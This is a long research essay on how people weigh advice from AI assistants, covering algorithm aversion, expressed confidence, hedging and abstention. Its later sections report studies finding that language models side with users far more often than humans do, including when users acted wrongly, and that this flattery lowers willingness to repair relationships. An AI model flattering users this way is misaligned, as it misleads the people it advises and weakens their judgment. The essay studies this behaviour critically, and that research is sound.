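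The differences matched participants' beliefs about the tasks. They generally expected an AI to do better than the average person on paintings, cities and incomes, and worse on sarcasm. When their belief in the adviser's superiority was one standard deviation stronger, their odds of responding to the advice were about 28% higher, but this belief had no clear link to how far they then moved their answers. This suggests that people use the machine label mainly as a clue to how good the advice is. But when the researchers told other groups that the advice on paintings was 65% or 95% accurate, belief in the adviser no longer predicted responding in the same way.

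The label had a smaller effect here than in the attraction experiment. If everyone who responded to the attraction advice moved 60% of the way toward it in both groups, a weight of 0.26 would mean that 43% of people responded and a weight of 0.38 would mean that 63% did, a gap of 20 points. Vodrahalli and colleagues found gaps of about 6 points, perhaps because they had already told participants how accurate the advice was. If people use the label as a clue to quality, it should matter less when they have better information. The label made no difference among 37 dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion, who responded to about 30% of the advice from either source, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in so small a group.

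Participants' responses depended far more on whether the advice agreed with them than on its label. The odds that they moved the slider were almost 80% lower when the advice favoured the option they had already chosen. Some could not have moved it because they were already at the end of the scale. But most of the movement in these experiments came from advice that contradicted people, so that is where the label had the most room to make a difference. If the same is true of personal advice, Ruth has little reason to ask herself whether she trusts a machine when it agrees with her.

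The two-step account has not been properly tested on advice of that kind. Participants received one position on a slider with no explanation, whereas Ruth's assistant may give her four suggestions with reasons for each. She could ignore three and follow one completely, so she may take the first step separately for each suggestion.

### What the pooled studies found

Meta-analyses generally find a small preference for people over machines that depends heavily on the situation. Jin, Yang, Freling and Janakiraman describe a "human superiority effect" in the *Journal of Public Policy & Marketing* special issue on generative AI. In experiments where people judged advice as bystanders, they rated human and AI content about equally, but where they had to decide whether to accept the advice, they preferred it from a human. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over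 AI* gives the example of health plans, which people rate just as highly when an AI produced them but are more willing to adopt when a person recommends them.

This is a reason to be careful with surveys and experiments that ask only how good AI advice seems. A person reading Ruth's conversation might admire the assistant's reply even if Ruth would rather have heard it from her sister. The preference for human advice was also weaker when the decision felt remote or had little personal relevance, which suggests it would be stronger for someone in Ruth's position. The association describes the effect as strong for decision-makers but gives no figure, so it is hard to compare with the other effects.

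*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis, reports that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for the decision to take account of them as individuals. Otherwise they prefer humans, with an average standardised effect of −0.50. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes the analysis as covering 163 studies and attempting to reconcile the 2015 and 2019 papers.

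Personal advice seems to fail the second condition almost by definition, since people asking about a friend or a marriage want an answer that fits their own case. The attraction experiment does not contradict this, because its participants were not asking about themselves. However, most of the machines in these studies could not hold a conversation, and an assistant that has just discussed Ruth's friend with her for 20 minutes may not seem impersonal. In the UK trial, people followed the advice slightly more often when the assistant had their personal details, which would fit this, though there are other possible explanations.

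The preference for humans also seems to be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people over two decades of experiments and found an average effect of −0.21. This means that a random person evaluating a human would respond more favourably than a random person evaluating an AI about 56% of the time. Reactions were worst toward robots and other machines with bodies, and milder toward AI assistants and plain algorithms. The average effect was close to zero in the most recent years, especially for judgments of competence, and it was smaller in more realistic studies. Both findings suggest that −0.21 overstates aversion to the chatbots people use now.

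However, the newer paper *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) found that customers respond less favourably to AI agents on average. It pooled 468 effect sizes from 82,751 participants. The studies covered businesses that replaced people with AI and businesses that added AI to a process that had not used it before. A customer who expected a person and got a chatbot may be annoyed, however good the advice is. This annoyance may not apply to someone who asks an assistant about a friend, because they may have had nobody else to ask.

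These analyses probably share many of the same experiments, so they do not confirm one another as strongly as their sample sizes suggest. They also combine ratings, purchases, stated intentions and choices, so their averages cannot be converted into a weight of advice. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, appreciation was stronger for attitudes than for behaviour, so an analysis with many ratings could make people look readier to act on a machine's advice than they are. It would be more useful to analyse these outcomes separately. Hirmas, Leib, Köbis and Shalvi planned such an analysis at the University of Amsterdam. In *Meta-analysis*, Shalvi (2023) asked other researchers for data on choices between advisers, attitudes toward them, and decisions before and after advice, to estimate the weight of algorithmic advice.

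### What the label is worth for chatbots

When someone has chosen to consult a chatbot, knowing that the advice comes from a machine probably changes its influence very little. If the question is personal, the label is more likely to reduce that influence modestly than to increase it. The judge-advisor experiments suggest that people give more weight to advice labeled as coming from a machine, but the questions were impersonal. The pooled studies suggest the opposite, though much of their evidence comes from older or less realistic machines.

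A machine label would have a noticeable but not dramatic effect on behaviour. Suppose half of the people in Ruth's position would act on a piece of advice from a human. If the label lowered their inclination to act by 0.21 standard deviations, about 42% would act on the same advice from an assistant. With a drop of 0.50 standard deviations, about 31% would. Both figures assume that everyone inclined enough to act does so, and the 31% figure is based on an average that includes many machines people had little reason to trust. The true share is probably closer to 50% than to 31%.

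The label's meaning has also changed. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people what an algorithm was, the most common kind of answer, at 42%, was mathematics, an equation or a calculation. Skill at calculation is a reason to trust a machine's guess at a stranger's weight, but not its opinion of a friendship. People who hear "AI" now are more likely to think of a chatbot they have used, and will judge it partly by how those conversations went, an effect that an experiment from 2018 cannot measure.

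Much of the remaining aversion to machine advice probably keeps people from asking for it. The experiments assigned people to a machine whether or not they wanted its advice, while the roughly one in five British adults who use chatbots for personal guidance chose to. Actual users should therefore discount the advice less than the average participant in an experiment, although some will ask out of curiosity and ignore the answer.

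Labeling advice as AI-generated is a weak safeguard. In the UK trial, most participants reported following the advice despite the label and the researchers' warning to be cautious.

The 2015 studies suggest that people would become warier if they saw the machine make mistakes, but they are less likely to notice mistakes when an assistant agrees with them. If the assistant tells Ruth that she was right to be furious, she can only check the answer against her own opinion, so it will seem right to her. An assistant that disagreed with her would seem wrong, even if its advice was better.

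## How an adviser's expressed confidence changes its influence

People generally give confident advice more weight, and the effect is largest when they cannot check whether the adviser is right. A confidence cue is anything in the advice that signals how sure the adviser is. For example, an assistant might tell Ruth that she should definitely talk to her friend, or only that talking might help. It might also argue the point in one sentence or in six paragraphs.

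### Why people take confidence as a sign of knowledge

Relying on an adviser's confidence makes sense if the adviser is well calibrated, meaning that when it claims to be 90% sure, for example, it is right nine times out of ten. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 40% chance that her friend knew the story was a secret, and an acquaintance with separate information tells her that the friend did know. If the acquaintance is right about such things 60% of the time, Ruth should raise her estimate to 50%. If he is right 90% of the time, she should raise it to 86%. She has no record of his past accuracy, so how sure he sounds may be her best clue to how likely he is to be right.

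*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) compares two psychological accounts of how people respond to an adviser's confidence. In the first, people presume that an adviser is well calibrated until they see evidence that it isn't. In the second, people use confidence as a mental shortcut (the "confidence heuristic"), with little thought about accuracy. Both predict that a confident adviser will have more influence when there is no evidence about its accuracy.

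Early experiments could not show whether people were making a mistake by following confident advisers. Sniezek and Van Swol found in 2001 that more confident advisers had more influence on judges who got no feedback. But as Sah and colleagues point out, those advisers chose their own confidence levels, and the more confident ones tended to be more accurate. The advisers also earned more when the judge was right, and the judges knew this, so it was reasonable for them to follow the more confident advisers.

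Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, separated the effect of an adviser's confidence from that of accuracy. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three. Confidence also affected how knowledgeable the advisers seemed in the two experiments that tested this. Some students may simply have wanted a clear answer, since "95% likely to rise" is easier to act on than "60% likely".

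Some people distrust high confidence. In experiments on financial advice, product performance and sport, reported in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who think reflectively rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This pattern disappeared when the situation seemed fairly certain, so they presumably reasoned that a real expert would know how hard the future is to predict. Advisers could also seem more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next, even if this lowered their average confidence.

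### When people can check the adviser

Sah and colleagues tested how people respond to a confident adviser when they can see whether the adviser is right. Participants, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs and could win prizes for accuracy. Each participant had one fictional adviser, who gave a ten-pound range and said how confident they were in it. Confident advisers stated 95% confidence on average, and unsure ones 30%. The researchers varied whether the advice was right separately from how confident the adviser was.

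In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. The adviser's confidence then made no significant difference to how far they moved toward later advice, but the adviser's accuracy did. The average weight of advice was 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones. Participants also rated confident inaccurate advisers less credible than unsure inaccurate ones (2.2 versus 2.8 out of 5).

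In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 377 people to get free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, no feedback, or feedback that cost them a lottery ticket each time.

| Feedback in Sah and colleagues' second study | Participants | Weight of advice, unsure adviser (about 30%) | Weight of advice, confident adviser (about 95%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Free | 120 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| At a price | 126 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
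| None | 131 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

When feedback was free, the difference in influence between confident and unsure advisers was not statistically significant. Without feedback, the difference was 0.33, and whether the advice was right had no effect because participants had no way to tell.

Confidence also discouraged people from checking. When feedback had a price, 53% of participants with an unsure adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Among people who never bought feedback, the weight of advice was 0.42 for unsure advisers and 0.83 for confident ones, but confidence made no difference among buyers. Participants chose whether to buy, so the buyers may have been more careful to begin with.

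Participants rated confident, accurate advisers as less credible when they had no feedback on the advisers' accuracy than when they had seen them succeed (3.5 against 4.4 out of 5), but they moved about equally far toward the advice in both cases. People who say they don't fully trust an assistant may therefore still give its confident answers a lot of weight.

These results allow a rough comparison of the same advice at 60% and 90% confidence. Suppose a participant without feedback guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds and the adviser estimates 180. At the two levels tested, the participant would move to 168 pounds if the adviser was about 30% sure and to 178 if it was about 95% sure. If the weight of advice rises in a straight line between those levels, it would be about 0.75 at 60% confidence and 0.90 at 90%. The participant would then end at about 173 pounds with 60% confidence and 177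 with 90%.

The rise may not be linear. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in an earlier experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people tended to trust an AI when its stated confidence was above 80% and to be sceptical when it was below 60%. If most of the change happens between 60% and 80%, the gap between 60% and 90% confidence would be closer to 0.33 than to 0.15.

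The meaning of a confidence percentage also depends on how many answers are possible. The advisers in the weight task chose among 14 ranges, so a random guess would be right 7% of the time, and 60% confidence is far above that. On a yes-or-no question, 60% is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

All the weights in the table are well above the 39% average that Bailey and colleagues found across the advice literature. One reason is that the researchers told participants the advisers had seen full-body photographs. Another is that the formula for calculating the weights counted movement away from the advice as movement toward it. The difference in weight between confident and unsure advisers is therefore more informative than either weight alone.

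### Personal advice rarely comes with feedback

Personal advice is most like the condition with no feedback, because Ruth may never find out whether the assistant was right. Prims and Moore (2017) write in *Overconfidence over the lifespan* that everyday feedback is often "spotty, delayed, and biased". It is also private, so if other people had bad results from similar advice, Ruth won't hear about them.

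She could look for other evidence by asking her sister for her opinion, which takes some time and might be embarrassing. The lottery-ticket results suggest she is less likely to do this if the assistant sounded sure.

People who get no feedback may also judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them, especially on points where they feel certain. Experiments with simulated advisers suggest that this works when the adviser and the person make independent mistakes, but it distorts trust when they make the same ones. An agreeable assistant that has heard only Ruth's account is likely to repeat her mistakes. If it misreads the friend's motives as she did, their agreement will make its confidence seem justified.

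### What language models know and what users think they know

A language model has a kind of internal confidence, which researchers can measure as the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Users normally see only the model's wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the internal confidence that wording conveys to users.

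In a set of experiments, 301 Americans each saw 40 questions with an AI model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions were either exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, or trivia answered by GPT-4o. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations and generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

Participants were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the correct answer about 75 to 78% of the time. Participants' confidence was higher for the correct answer only 59 to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

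In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. For all three models, the 179 participants trusted the answers more as the stated confidence rose. The confidence wording may not explain the whole effect, because explanations that began with "I am not sure" often went on to give reasons for doubt.

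Longer explanations also raised participants' confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations, 24 to 34 for the short ones, and about nine for the shortest versions, which gave no reasons. This matters for personal advice because assistants tend to answer at length, and Ruth may take a six-paragraph answer as evidence that the assistant has understood her friend.

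However, making someone more confident in an answer is different from changing their mind. *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) had 118 students answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions and revise their answers after seeing advice from a GPT model. Adding a written justification did not significantly change how much weight the students gave the advice. So small a sample could miss a modest effect, but the result counts against the idea that people discount advice mainly because they haven't heard the reasons for it.

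Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence should help. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses in which the two already matched. People's estimates of whether the model was right became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Most participants knew too little to improve on an answer even when they had reason to doubt it.

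Unless prompted to, models do not reliably match their wording to their internal confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that phrases such as "I think" and "probably" are often miscalibrated. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research in which models hedged little and stated an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. The 94% figure dates from 2023, and models have become far more accurate since. High confidence is therefore more often justified on factual questions, but this is little evidence that it is justified in advice about a quarrel.

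### How much hedging reduces reliance

Small changes in wording can have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024), people saw only the phrase that introduced an answer and said whether they would rely on it. Only 4% would after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The percentages move in steps of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. The plain "I would answer it's" also scored 68%. People seem to treat an answer without a hedge as fairly confident, so an assistant can influence them without saying it is confident.

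Expressed confidence has a smaller effect when people can see the whole answer and look things up. In September 2023, researchers gave 404 American crowd workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use the web. Some also saw answers from an AI that was right exactly half the time. Those participants gave the same answer as the AI 81% of the time, compared with 58% for people who never saw its answers. When half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", agreement fell to 75%. These hedges also raised participants' accuracy from 64% to 73%, about the same as that of people without the AI. Impersonal hedges such as "It's unclear, but" had a smaller effect on overall agreement that was not statistically significant.

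Fregosi and colleagues had 184 people answer 20 logic puzzles, each before and after seeing advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right half the time and described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence matched its correctness, but by only two points when it was confidently wrong or hesitantly right.

Participants who started with a wrong answer usually accepted correct advice when the AI expressed high confidence and usually rejected it when the AI expressed only slight confidence. Hedging can therefore lead people to ignore good advice. But each puzzle came with the same confidence level for every participant, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the effect.

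An AI's expressed doubt may reduce reliance more than its expressed confidence increases it. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, low stated confidence reduced users' trust in the AI and their agreement with it, and made them take longer. High stated confidence raised trust only slightly and made users' performance slightly worse. This fits the finding that people already treat plain answers as fairly confident. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), high AI certainty also made people surer of their own decisions, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

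More detailed ways of showing uncertainty can instead increase an adviser's influence. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertain words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more, but didn't make them better at finding errors. They may have assumed that everything unmarked was correct. Marking the uncertainty of the whole answer instead lowered their confidence in their own final answers. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) conclude that human advisers may become more persuasive by putting a reasonable range around a numerical estimate. The range may help because it suggests that the adviser has measured the uncertainty.

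### From factual questions to personal ones

Nearly all of these results come from questions with definite answers, such as a stranger's weight or the solution to a puzzle. On such questions, "I'm not sure" clearly means that the answer may be wrong. If an assistant tells Ruth that it isn't sure she should confront her friend, it could mean that it can't predict how the friend will react, that the arguments are evenly balanced, or that it is being tactful. Calibration is also harder to define for this kind of advice, because it may not be possible to check "I'm 90% sure you should confront her" against what happens, as one could with "I'm 90% sure she will apologise".

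*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that most research on reliance has examined accuracy, explanations and trustworthiness, while personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. People may then also consider whether the adviser shares their values. If so, confidence would matter less, since a firm recommendation from an assistant whose values seem wrong could put them off. But the same paper cites evidence that AI advice influences moral judgments even when the advice is inconsistent, and people who overlook inconsistency probably don't check whether the adviser's confidence is justified.

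Confidence probably affects personal advice in the same direction, because the conditions that make people rely on it are all present, but the size of the effect is less certain. Participants guessing a stranger's weight had little to go on, whereas Ruth has known her friend for years and has her own reasons to weigh against an adviser's confidence. The 0.33 difference between confident and unsure advisers is therefore better treated as an upper limit for advice that contradicts her. It does not apply to advice that agrees with her, because weight of advice cannot measure the influence of such advice.

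### Assistants that sometimes decline to advise

An assistant can also express doubt by giving no recommendation. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's acceptance of the advice they do receive. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or managing debt. These decisions were closer to everyday life than logic puzzles, but they were hypothetical, and each had two good options and several clearly worse ones.

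One group had an AI that advised on every decision. The other group read in the instructions that its AI gave advice when its input would be beneficial, but the AI actually gave none on two randomly chosen decisions, showing only the message "No advice available." Participants never learned whether their choices were right. On the last two decisions, the AI in both groups recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

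The effect of the AI sometimes declining to advise depended on how much people thought they knew about money. Among the quarter or so who rated their financial skills highest, 38.2% switched when the AI always advised and 53.3% when it sometimes declined. Among everyone else, the rates were 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. These differences cancel out across all participants, so the average was about 64% in both conditions.

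An AI that sometimes declined to advise seems to have kept self-rated experts from tiring of its advice. When their first answer was wrong, their acceptance of the advice fell from 57% to 41% over the session if the AI always advised, but stayed above 60% if it sometimes declined. The researchers found no sign that silence worked as a confidence cue, since declining did not make these experts more confident in the recommendations the AI did give.

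Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgment. Self-rated experts reported less effort when the AI sometimes declined, but the researchers estimate that the reduced effort accounts for only about two of the 15 percentage points. The 15-point figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 115 self-rated experts split between two conditions.

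By design, the experiment excluded the main reason for an assistant to decline, which is to avoid giving bad advice. Its AI was always right and declined at random, without giving a reason. An assistant that declined to judge Ruth's friend after hearing only one side could explain why and suggest that she ask the friend what happened. She might find this less satisfying than a firm answer, but she would not start that conversation with a confident verdict from the assistant.

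## What agreement does to judgments about one's own conflicts

People become more confident when others agree with them, even if the agreement tells them nothing new. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) asked people to estimate the calories in portions of food, then showed them three advisers' opinions and let them revise their estimates. Participants also rated their confidence and bet on their own accuracy, according to *Echo Chamber Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Sometimes the three opinions were independent, and sometimes the researchers sampled them so that they were likely to agree. Participants were more accurate with the independent opinions but more confident with the agreeing ones.

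Suppose a participant and three advisers all have the same error variance, v. If their errors are independent, the average of the four estimates has an error variance of v/4. If each pair of errors has a correlation of r, the average has an error variance of (1 + 3r)v/4. At r = 0.8 this is 0.85v, so averaging in the advisers' estimates removes only 15% of the participant's error variance, compared with 75% if the errors are independent. The advisers' agreement mostly shows that they make the same mistakes as the participant, even though it looks like confirmation.

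Agreement probably has a similar effect on opinions about questions that have no right answer. Koriat, Adiv and Schwarz (2016) describe a common view in psychology that consensus strengthens people's confidence in their beliefs and attitudes as well as their perceptions. If Ruth and her friend have both behaved badly, an assistant that agrees with Ruth might make her surer that the fault is all her friend's and less willing to apologise for her own part.

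### How often assistants take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens. Before their experiments, they measured how often 11 language models affirmed what users had done or planned to do, and reported that the models did so 49% more often than humans. This figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, although Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the models as "49 percent more likely" to affirm the user. On 3,027 general requests for advice, humans affirmed the person's actions 39% of the time and the models about 87% of the time, so the models were more than twice as likely to do so.

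These rates cover only replies that explicitly affirmed or rejected the user's actions, which for a typical model were 885 of the 3,027. Most of these replies sided with the user, but most replies overall took no clear position.

The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about when a document was sent. The models affirmed 47% of those on which they took a clear position.

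The most widely quoted result comes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers decide whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the verdict went against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. In one case, someone who found no bins in a park left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. The human reply was that they should have taken the rubbish home, but GPT-4o called their intention to clean up commendable.

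The human rate of siding with these posters is 0% only because the researchers chose posts where voters had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Different voters might have sided with some of these posters, so some of the 51% may not be sycophancy. Reddit users who judge these posts may also be harsher than most people.

Meng raised a related objection in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). According to the extracts in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng argued that highly rated online comments and expert replies may not reflect how people respond to each other in ordinary life, where they are often sycophantic too. Meng also warned that making assistants less sycophantic could make them seem less empathetic and less useful.

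Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right human comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They had chosen people with no stake in the dispute because users often see AI as a neutral outsider, and they got similar results when they used the judgments of online crowd workers instead of Reddit users. This answers the complaint that Reddit users are unusually harsh, but crowd workers are strangers too. A relative might take someone's side as readily as an AI does, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether friends would differ from the models more or less than strangers do.

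The models are also old now. Anthropic's figures for its own models suggest that newer ones may flatter users less, at least about relationships.

### Three experiments on admitting fault

The experiments had 2,405 American participants. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. One poster had told relatives at Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law had a miscarriage. Reddit users had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the posters. Participants didn't know about either verdict. Each read one AI-written reply, which either took the poster's side or told the poster they were in the wrong.

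One of these experiments also varied the tone of the reply, which was either warm and friendly or neutral and machine-like. The other varied the label, so that some participants believed a person had written the reply and others believed an AI had.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The conflicts were fairly minor, such as one over leaving someone out of a party. GPT-4o had instructions to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable for half of the participants, and as unreasonable and morally unacceptable for the other half.

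Participants in all three experiments then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing their behaviour. The table compares people who got agreement with people who got disapproval.

| Experiment in Cheng and colleagues | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair |
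|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, label varied | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The percentages are relative to the average rating given by the people who got disapproval, so they depend on how the scale is numbered. On a scale from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same 1.04-point difference would have been a 33% increase.

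Standardised effects avoid this problem. The confidence intervals in Cheng and colleagues imply that individual ratings in the live chat had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points for feeling in the right and 1.9 for willingness to repair, which makes the standardised effects about 0.64 and 0.26. A random person who got agreement would have about a 67% chance of feeling more in the right than a random person who got disapproval. The same calculation for the imagined conflicts gives effects of roughly 1.2 and 0.9 on feeling in the right, and 0.9 and 0.6 on willingness to repair.

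The effect on willingness to repair matters more for Ruth's friendship, and it is fairly small in real conflicts. An effect of 0.26 on intentions would become about 0.14 on behaviour, going by the ratio between the two in Webb and Sheeran's meta-analysis. With an effect of that size, if half of the people who got disapproval went on to apologise, about 44% of those who got agreement would.

The researchers also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of the people who had read disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but the recipients were fictional, so participants risked nothing by apologising. The researchers also asked participants to explain why they were right or wrong, which practically invited those who thought they were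 wrong to say so.

Agreeing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often than disapproving ones, which may partly explain this effect. If an assistant only tells Ruth that her anger makes sense, she has no more reason than before to wonder why her friend repeated the story.

### Tone, source and apparent objectivity

Neither a warm tone nor the belief that a person had written the replies made a significant difference to how far agreement shifted participants' judgments. Participants did rate replies more highly, and trust the writer more, when they thought a person had written them. The experiments could have missed differences in the effect of agreement smaller than about half a point on the seven-point scale. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that labeling advice as AI-generated is a weak safeguard.

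Agreement had a larger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. With each one-unit increase in perceived objectivity, the difference between the effects of agreement and disapproval grew by 0.72 points for feeling in the right and by 0.52 for willingness to repair. This may be because people discount praise from someone they think is on their side but accept it from someone who seems impartial. But perceived objectivity was not randomly assigned, so people who found a reply convincing may have called it objective for that reason, whichever side it took.

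People seem to be poor at noticing when an assistant is taking their side. Participants described the agreeing assistants as "fair" and "honest", and according to Stanford's account of the research (2026), they rated both kinds of assistant as objective at the same rate. Agreement can also be hard to recognise when the assistant takes the user's side by contradicting them. In one of the researchers' examples, a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant answers "You did what's right for you".

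### Why the effect was smallest in real conflicts

The average ratings suggest that the effect on feeling in the right was smaller in real conflicts because disapproval did less to make people doubt themselves. People who got disapproval averaged about 3.3 in the experiment on tone, 3.6 in the experiment on labels and 4.2 in the live chat. (Dividing each difference in the table by its percentage gives these approximate averages.) People who got agreement averaged between 5.1 and 5.3 in all three, so they were about equally sure of themselves whether the conflict was imagined or real.

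Egocentric discounting would predict this. Participants who imagined a conflict knew only what they had read in a short description, so they had little reason to resist the verdict that followed. People discussing their own conflict remembered what the other person had said, and had probably gone over their own defence many times.

The disputes also differed. The researchers had chosen the imagined ones because the poster seemed to be in the wrong, so the disapproving reply was reasonable. In the real conflicts, some participants may have done nothing wrong and had good reason to reject the criticism.

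Willingness to repair followed a different pattern. People who got disapproval averaged around 5 in all three experiments. Those who got agreement averaged just under 4 for imagined conflicts and a little over 4 for real ones, so agreement discouraged repair less when the relationship was real. People may want to make peace with a friend whoever was at fault. Ruth could be convinced that she was right and still apologise to keep the friend.

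These comparisons across experiments are only suggestive, because the conflicts and the participants were different.

### How much of the difference comes from agreement

The experiments compared agreement with disapproval, so the 1.04-point difference in the live chat includes any drop that disapproval caused. If agreement and disapproval contributed equally, agreement would have raised people's sense of being in the right by 0.52 points compared with a neutral conversation, a standardised effect of about 0.32. If agreement accounted for a fifth of the difference, the standardised effect would be about 0.13. The experiment cannot separate the effect of agreement from that of disapproval, because it had no neutral condition and participants gave their ratings only after the conversation.

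There is some reason to think disapproval accounted for more than half. Most people probably begin a conversation about their own conflict thinking they were mostly in the right, so agreement can't change their view as much. In the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people were much more likely to change an answer when the advice contradicted it than when the advice supported it. But people resist criticism of their own conduct, which would limit the effect of disapproval.

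A disapproving reply is a reasonable comparison for the imagined conflicts. If the poster was in the wrong, the disapproving reply was the better advice, and the difference shows how much an agreeable assistant distorts people's judgment compared with a frank one. The argument doesn't work for the live chat, where the assistant had instructions to disapprove of everyone. It would have criticised even a participant who had done nothing wrong, and made that person's judgment worse. Greater willingness to apologise isn't always an improvement either, because someone whose partner objects to all their friendships may already apologise too much.

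The agreeing assistant in the live chat was also more realistic than the other one. It endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, while the other condemned everyone who asked for advice, which ordinary assistants don't do. The difference between the assistants people actually use is therefore likely to be smaller than the experiment suggests.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as implicit approval. This is plausible, because someone who confesses to something and hears no criticism may conclude that there was nothing to criticise. But a comparison with neutral replies would still be useful to developers. If neutral replies work much like approval, then toning down an assistant's praise will do little to change how users see their own conduct, and only open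 disagreement will.

### Comparisons with a neutral assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues, who include Cheng and Lee, did make this comparison. For their neutral assistant, a model wrote a reply without instructions to take a side, and a second step removed any remaining validating language. In their longer trial, participants rated how much the assistants validated and challenged them, and the ratings matched the intended behavior. It is therefore possible to build a neutral assistant, although some users may still take its replies as approval.

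One of their experiments, with 1,099 participants, tested whether a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant makes people think worse of the other person in a conflict. Compared with the neutral assistant, it did not make participants blame the other person more or try less to see that person's side. The researchers were testing one possible explanation for why people who used the sycophantic assistant in their three-week trial became less satisfied with their social lives.

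The experiment was large enough for this result to be informative. With about 550 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.17. If agreement accounted for half of the difference in the live chat, its effect would be 0.32, which the experiment would almost certainly have detected. This suggests that agreement alone affects how people see a conflict less than the *Science* results seem to imply.

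However, the two studies measured different things. Ruth might become surer that she behaved well without blaming her friend more, for example if the assistant persuades her that the quarrel was a misunderstanding. The 1,099-person experiment also doesn't show whether agreement makes people less willing to apologise. The results would all be consistent if agreement made people feel better about their own conduct, while most of the difference in willingness to repair the relationship came from the disapproving assistant.

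Agreement did have other effects. In an experiment with 391 people who discussed a personal situation of their own, the sycophantic assistant scored higher than a neutral one for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next (standardised effect 0.39), but no higher for practical advice and new perspectives. This fits the calorie experiment, in which agreement made people more confident but no better informed. However, participants were rating the assistant, not their certainty about their own views. In the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic assistant felt more certain than those whose assistant challenged them, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one.

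In another experiment, with 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic assistant were more likely to feel that they had discussed the situation enough (0.26). They also expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (0.18). Both effects are small, but they could increase the assistant's influence. If Ruth decides that she has talked enough about the quarrel, she won't hear her sister point out that Ruth once repeated a secret too.

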